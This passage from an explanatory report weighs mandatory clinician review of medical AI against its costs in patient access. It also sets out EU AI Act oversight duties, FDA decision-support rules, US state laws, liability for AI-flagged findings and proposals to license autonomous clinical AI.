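Being cared for by another person may matter in itself, apart from any effect on health. This reason for human involvement doesn't depend on humans being better with words than AI, and they may not be. *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* (Kolata, 2026) describes how Jonathan Chen, an internist at Stanford, practises with a chatbot before he talks to a dying patient about a feeding tube. He is uncomfortable with how good the chatbot is. John Lantos, a bioethicist, predicts that AI will counsel patients and discuss their prognosis while doctors "insert the stents". Even Wachter thinks the doctor-patient relationship may be less irreplaceable than physicians believe, according to KevinMD.

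Some patients will feel that kind words from software aren't kindness, because the software has nothing at stake. That seems a good reason to want a person in the room, but a nurse with no authority over the diagnosis can provide the company and conversation these patients want. Requiring doctors to review an AI's outputs could even leave them less time to spend with patients.

People may trust a hospital more if they believe a doctor checks everything. But if doctors mostly click to approve the AI's output without reviewing it, that trust is mistaken. Publishing how often the AI is wrong and what the hospital does about its errors would give people a better reason to trust the hospital.

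### What does required review cost?

If a clinician must approve every decision, clinicians' time limits how much care patients can get. McCormick (2026), in *As a family doc, I'm not ready to surrender*, defends human primary care and is angry at executives who predict its end. He also reports that his next available appointment is a month away by telemedicine and three to four months away in person. He wants more doctors, which would be an excellent solution, but training them takes years.

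In an invented example, 1,000 patients need treatment and clinicians have time for 600. Of the patients who get no care, 20% suffer serious harm, compared with 4% of those the AI treats alone and 3% of those whose treatment a clinician reviews.

| Rule | Patients reviewed | Patients treated by AI alone | Patients without care | Patients harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clinician must approve every treatment | 600 | 0 | 400 | 98 |
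| AI treats everyone alone | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 40 |
| Clinicians review as many as they can, and AI treats the rest | 600 | 400 | 0 | 34 |

In this scenario, clinician review makes each reviewed patient safer, but requiring it for everyone more than doubles the number of patients harmed compared with AI alone, because those whom clinicians can't review go without care. The requirement would do better than AI alone only if clinicians could review more than about 94% of patients. The result also depends heavily on how dangerous it is to go without care. If only 5% of untreated patients came to serious harm, 38 patients would be harmed under the requirement and 40 under AI alone.

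If the AI is so accurate that review makes decisions worse, as Emanuel and his co-authors predict, the 600 patients who do see a clinician also lose out. Emanuel has written in *The Atlantic* that people who ignore the evidence could "hold untold numbers of Americans back from better health", a claim that The Blaze quotes and disputes. Nobody has measured this harm. It is also easier to overlook than an injury caused by an AI, because someone whose illness gets worse on a waiting list may never learn that software could have treated her.

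Wachter makes a related point in his book. According to KFF's *The Business of Health with Chip Kahn*, he argues that AI doesn't have to be perfect, only better than a system that already fails patients. But he expects a divided system, in which doctors using AI provide the best care and AI-only care is medicine's "economy class". If he is right that care is better with a doctor involved, governments shouldn't let AI-only care become an excuse for giving poor patients worse care. On Emanuel's view, patients who pay extra for a doctor would get worse care than AI alone would provide.

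Hospitals would still need skilled clinicians if they ended routine review. Emanuel points out that they will need doctors who can work without AI when the power fails or a cyberattack disables the computers. Someone also has to treat the patients the AI hands over to doctors and notice when its error rate doubles. A hospital that stops paying doctors to approve outputs should spend part of the savings on maintaining these skills.

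## What does the law require, and who answers for mistakes?

The European Union's main rule on human oversight of AI is Article 14 of the AI Act, whose heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including most AI that counts as a medical device. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. For the chest-scan software, the provider is the software company and the deployer is the hospital.

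### Article 14, clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (paragraph 1). This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when a system is used as intended and when it is misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee (paragraph 2). Approving AI drafts without reading them is arguably foreseeable misuse, so providers should probably plan for doctors who do this.

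Paragraph 3 requires the oversight to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build safeguards into the software, specify safeguards for the hospital to carry out, or do both. Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable the overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Example with the chest-scan software |
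|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that it misses five cancers in 50, and notice if it starts flagging twice as many scans |
| 4(b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias | Remember that a cleared scan can still show a tumour |
| 4(c) | Interpret its output correctly | Know that only about a third of flagged patients have cancer |
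| 4(d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Delete the box around the scar |
| 4(e) | Intervene or stop it, so that it halts in a safe state | Switch it off and send every scan for ordinary reading |

Article 14's clause on automation bias requires only awareness, and a radiologist who knows about the bias can still follow a wrong suggestion. The article doesn't set a minimum rate at which wrong suggestions must be corrected, or require anyone to measure that rate.

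Paragraph 5 concerns remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The legislators evidently knew how to require human approval of every output, but they did so only for biometrics, not for medicine. Toro-Tobon and colleagues list the EU among the bodies that recommend clinicians approve AI outputs, but Article 14 itself seems to allow the AI to act while a person on the loop watches and can step in.

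### What the hospital must do

The provider must ensure that the system meets the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the hospital must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend the system and tell both the provider and the authorities.

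Article 26's requirements resemble the four conditions for real oversight described earlier, except that they don't mention time. "Support" might include time, but the article also leaves hospitals free to organise their own resources. A hospital that trains its radiologists well but gives them ten seconds per scan would be hard to fault on the wording alone.

Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but only for systems listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as recruitment. Medical devices come under Annex I, so a patient may have no right under this clause to be told that software read their scan.

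### When do these duties apply?

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't yet apply to medical devices. A 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved the start date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms. Summaries of the amendment also mention 2 December 2027, which is the date for systems listed in Annex III.

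Taylor Wessing, a law firm, explains in *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* why most medical AI is affected. A device that is AI, or uses AI as a safety component, is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Most diagnostic software needs that assessment, but a few low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves may fall outside the high-risk category. The device industry had lobbied for a single set of rules under device law, but the trade association MedTech Europe concedes in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that the industry didn't get one.

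The rules could still change before 2028. Taylor Wessing notes that the Commission can limit AI Act requirements that duplicate device law, and that a December 2025 proposal would apply the Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. Products already on the market also have a grace period, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Under the original Act, older systems came under the high-risk rules only if their design later changed significantly. A hospital could therefore be using software in 2030 that was not designed with Article 14 in mind.

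### Human review as a boundary in US law

US law uses the clinician differently. Her ability to check a recommendation can take the software outside the FDA's regulation of medical devices altogether. The rule comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on it. The consultancy Innolitics has transcribed the version of 29 January in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). Software is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

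1. It isn't intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It is intended to support or give recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
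4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

A program that reads a patient's cholesterol results and lists suitable drugs is a device if it shows the list to the patient, because the third criterion covers only recommendations to professionals. If the program instead sends the list to a doctor, along with the guideline and the facts about the patient that led to each suggestion, it is not a device, even though its calculations may be the same. The company then doesn't need the FDA's clearance to sell it.

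Adding a doctor isn't always enough, as other cases from the guidance show.

| Software shown to a clinician | Is it a device? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks chemotherapy drugs and supplies the studies behind the ranking | No | She can check the basis |
| Ranks depression treatments without supplying the full studies | Yes | She can't check the basis |
| Raises an alarm for possible sepsis | Yes | She has too little time to check |
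| Locates a suspected nodule on a scan | Yes | It analyses an image |

The FDA explains the rule on urgent decisions by citing automation bias, which it says gets worse when people lack time to consider other information. But it doesn't define "time-critical". The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points this out and adds that the guidance still focuses on tools for professionals rather than patients.

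The 2026 guidance also loosens oversight of software that gives only one recommendation. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, such software previously had to offer a list to avoid regulation. The FDA now says it won't enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A list doesn't guarantee that doctors will think independently, even though a single answer sounds riskier because it leaves them less to choose from. In the radiology experiment with GPT-4, the doctors who saw five possible diagnoses were the most likely to follow a wrong first choice.

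A more serious weakness is that the fourth criterion depends on what the software is intended to let a clinician do. A company can satisfy it with clear labels and good references even if busy doctors accept every suggestion unread. The law then relies on the doctor's review for products that the FDA hasn't checked. As a result, according to Toro-Tobon and colleagues, diagnostic AI in radiology is regulated, but the general-purpose language models that doctors use in primary care often aren't, and neither are many of the risk scores that emergency departments develop themselves.

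### State laws that turn on review

Some US states attach other consequences to human review. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, covers messages about a patient's clinical information that health care providers produce with generative AI. As enacted, it requires a notice that AI wrote the message and instructions for reaching a human. The provider can omit both if a licensed or certified professional has read and reviewed the message.

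This exemption is sensible if the professional reads carefully. But in the simulation with planted errors, many doctors sent faulty drafts unedited. Their patients would have received a mistaken message and, in California, no warning that AI had written it. A doctor who sends a draft without reading it hasn't met the exemption's condition, but the patient can't tell.

California's Senate Bill 1120, which took effect at the same time, allows insurers to use AI in their reviews, but AI may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent professional has to make that determination. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the law as a ban on using AI to deny coverage, which is broader than the enacted text. How much the law protects patients depends on how long the professional spends on each case.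 Someone reviewing 300 proposed refusals in an eight-hour day would have 96 seconds for each.

Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. It lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative and supporting tasks but requires them to review and approve any treatment plan or therapeutic recommendation that AI produces. AI may not make therapeutic decisions by itself or conduct therapeutic communication with clients, even if a therapist later reviews what it did. Whether a company could offer something like the mental-health coach in Illinois would depend on whether the coach's conversations with clients count as therapy.

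These laws may not stay as they are. Penn LDI reports that states are considering more than 250 bills that affect AI.

The World Health Organization (WHO) also recommends that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, according to Toro-Tobon and colleagues. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* lists human autonomy, transparency, accountability, inclusiveness and safety among WHO's founding principles for AI in health care. WHO guidance can influence national laws, but it doesn't bind hospitals or make anyone liable to an injured patient.

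### One thyroid nodule, two ways to be sued

None of these rules determines who is liable when a patient is harmed. In a case that Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe, a doctor examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a benign cyst, but the AI flags it as highly suspicious. She can accept the flag and order a biopsy, or override it and send the patient home.

In a typical negligence claim, the patient has to show that a reasonably careful doctor would have acted differently and that the mistake caused harm. AI output that conflicts with the doctor's decision doesn't prove either point, but the patient's lawyer can show it to the court.

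| | The nodule is benign | The nodule is cancer |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts the flag | The patient has a needless biopsy and could sue if it causes injury | The patient gets an early diagnosis |
| She overrides the flag | The patient avoids a needless biopsy | The patient could sue over the delay, and the record shows an ignored warning |

A doctor who thought only about lawsuits would accept every AI flag, because overriding them would expose her to more possible claims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI flags nodules in 1,000 patients that the doctor considers benign, and that 20 of those patients have cancer. If she overrides every flag, 20 patients are diagnosed late and may have a claim. If she accepts every flag, 980 patients have a needless biopsy, but only about five of the 1,000 biopsies cause an injury worth suing over.

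Fear of liability could make doctors less likely to correct an AI's false alarms, even when they recognise them, and that may be bad medicine. *The current landscape of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, a surgeon's perspective, points out that managing thyroid disease often means watching and waiting or doing less. A biopsy with an unclear result can lead to unnecessary surgery.

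Liability can extend beyond the doctor. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* says that a doctor might be liable for a decision-support tool's error because she makes the final decision. A health care organisation may share liability if it used an untested tool or failed to train its staff, and the developer may be liable if the system is flawed. In the thyroid case, a patient injured by an unnecessary biopsy could argue that the hospital never checked the AI on its own patients. If a patient's cancer went undiagnosed because the doctor overrode a correct flag, the developer would have a strong defence because its software was right.

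Developers may also have limited their liability in advance. *From Algorithm to Bedside* notes that the clinician "continues to carry medico-legal exposure" that the manufacturer often disclaims. A disclaimer in a contract with the hospital won't necessarily defeat a patient's claim, but it can determine which defendant pays.

### How might a jury see it?

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that overriding an AI is legally risky. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. 50% sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed, compared with 73% when the AI had found it. For a missed lung cancer, the figures were 64% and 79%. The radiologist made the same mistake in each version, so the AI's correct answer made the radiologist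 look more culpable.

Accepting an AI's advice sometimes protects a doctor. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had 2,000 US adults judge a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably if she accepted the advice. When it recommended unusual care, she gained no similar advantage by rejecting the advice and providing standard care.

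For the thyroid nodule, the doctor's liability would therefore depend largely on the guidelines. If they call for a biopsy, a doctor who overrides the AI also departs from the guidelines. If they call for observation, a doctor who overrides the AI provides standard care, but a jury may still fault her for ignoring the warning.

These participants read short summaries and didn't deliberate with other jurors, hear opposing experts or see an injured patient. Many real claims settle before a jury hears them. The experiments are better evidence of which way an AI's answer pushes people's judgements than of how often doctors would lose in court. A doctor who overrode an AI's flag could tell the jury how often the AI raises false alarms, if her hospital has measured it.

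### Does review shift the blame to clinicians?

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that keeping a "clinician in the loop" moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, who become the final guarantors of systems whose workings they can't inspect. A legal and policy expert interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* compared this to a football team that sends "everybody off the field except the goalie".

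Blaming a doctor for an error she couldn't have noticed is unfair and ineffective, because the threat of a lawsuit can't give her the information she lacks. W. Nicholson Price, as summarised in The Regulatory Review, gives the example of an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital that developed it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned to recognise features of that hospital's physical environment instead of the disease. A doctor looking at one X-ray at a time could hardly have worked that out. Price also notes that the racial make-up of the data was disclosed for fewer than 5% of the AI systems the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020, so a doctor often couldn't check whether a system had learned from patients like hers.

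Abulibdeh and colleagues, whose *Lancet* article HIFA summarises, think the problem is also political. They say current governance places responsibility on individuals and hides the role of institutions. One of their proposals is to treat the AI as one voice in a clinical discussion. That seems attractive for a difficult cancer case, but it requires more time from clinicians who, by their account, don't have it.

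The criticism can go too far, because the thyroid doctor has examined the patient and has a realistic chance of spotting some errors. If she could never be liable for accepting a wrong output, she would have one less reason to look for them. A fairer rule would hold her responsible for what she could have noticed with the time and information she had, and others for the rest.

### Duties on developers and hospitals

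*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes dividing responsibility among developers, hospitals and clinicians. Developers would define the intended use, document the system's limits and validate updates. Hospitals would handle purchasing, local testing, training, monitoring and incidents. Clinicians would interpret the output for their own patients. The EU's AI Act partly follows this approach. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 2026, explicitly treat software as a product whose maker can be liable for defects.

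Abulibdeh and colleagues would go further and move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and use the tools. This would put the cost on those best placed to fix a fault. But a hospital that fears lawsuits might refuse a useful program, or buy it and shift the blame back to doctors by requiring them to certify that they have checked every output. Price also warns that many small or poorly funded hospitals lack the staff to test AI locally, and so fall back on their clinicians.

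In the short term, he would give clinicians clear, limited roles, with training and continuing support. In the long term, he wants regulators to test AI with minimal clinician involvement and experts to audit random samples once it is in use. Developers could then no longer assume that a doctor will catch what the software misses. But as with the mental-health coach, a random sample can miss rare errors.

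### A community's power to suspend an AI

Abulibdeh and colleagues also want community-owned governance with the authority to suspend harmful systems. Under Article 26, the hospital decides whether it has reason to suspend a system, and it may have a contract, a budget and a reputation to protect. Patients from a group for which the AI works poorly don't have that conflict of interest, and they may hear about a pattern of missed diagnoses before the hospital does.

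It is less clear who would speak for the community, or what evidence they would need to suspend a program. A cluster of missed diagnoses can occur by chance, and suspending a program that helps most patients also does harm. The community and the hospital could agree in advance on a trigger, such as any group having twice the average miss rate in a sample of a given size. The hospital would then have to publish its results by group, which would be useful even if nobody used the power to suspend.

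### Licensing the AI

The most ambitious alternative is to license autonomous AI somewhat as states license doctors. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) raised the question, prompted by a bill in Congress that would let AI prescribe without human sign-off. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a fuller proposal in *JAMA* in April 2026. Wachter and Emanuel agree on licensing even though they disagree about how much doctors will add to AI.

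Bergman explains the scheme to Penn LDI with the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its physicians. An AI would have to score at least as well as the median recent test-taker on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, and pass any relevant specialty exams. It would then work in the clinic under supervision, as a resident does, with clinicians reviewing its cases. If it did well, it would get a licence for a defined scope there, which might let it take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician. The licence would last a year or two, with monitoring throughout.

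Bergman proposes a new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight to run the system, funded by fees from developers. Its certification would bind the states, but they would keep control of matters such as supervision and scope of practice. The institution using the AI would also carry real responsibility. He argues that making existing clinicians more productive with AI can't close a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians, because the number of clinicians limits the gains.

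The exams are probably the least useful part. Language models have done well on medical licensing questions for years, and those questions include only facts that someone has already selected as relevant. The supervised period is a better test, but it would have to be long. Supervisors would need to review about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing an error at least once if it occurs once in 1,000 cases. If they noticed only half of such errors, they would need about 6,000. A rural clinic might take a year or more to see that many patients.

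AI also differs from doctors in two ways that are reasons to make its licence stricter than theirs. A software update can change how an AI behaves overnight in every clinic that uses it, so regulators would have to decide which updates need a new test. Every copy of a model also shares the same faults, whereas one doctor's dangerous habit affects her own patients. Neither difference shows that licensing is worse than the present arrangement, in which states such as Utah, with its prescription-renewal pilot, set their own terms.

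Others support licensing AI more strongly. The *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill that the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) offers to state lawmakers, would make autonomous AI a new class of health care provider that states could pay for its services. It would also distinguish these services from commercial medical devices. If a state adopted the bill, the quality of the state's testing would matter a great deal. Bergman thinks states shouldn't certify clinical competence at all.

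### Where clinicians are too few

Abulibdeh and colleagues write that oversight which depends on constant human availability is "structurally unrealistic and possibly risk-enhancing" in many low- and middle-income countries. If a country with very few doctors legally requires one to approve every AI output, it may in effect ban AI where medical care is scarcest.

Suppose an AI handles 200 consultations a day across several village clinics, and one district doctor supervises it. At three minutes each, reviewing them all would take her ten hours. If she has two hours, she can review 40. She could review the 30 cases the AI rates most dangerous and a random sample of ten from the remaining 170. In a month of 20 working days, she would have checked 200 of the cases the AI handled alone, which is enough to detect a high error rate but not a rare fatal mistake.

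Someone would still have to decide whether the AI was safe enough to start using. The government could test and certify it centrally, so that each village doesn't need its own expert. A poorer country that accepted another country's approval to save money would be taking a risk, since the pneumonia algorithm failed when it was moved to a different hospital. A trial in a few of the clinics, with the district doctor reviewing every case for the first months, would cost more but be much safer.
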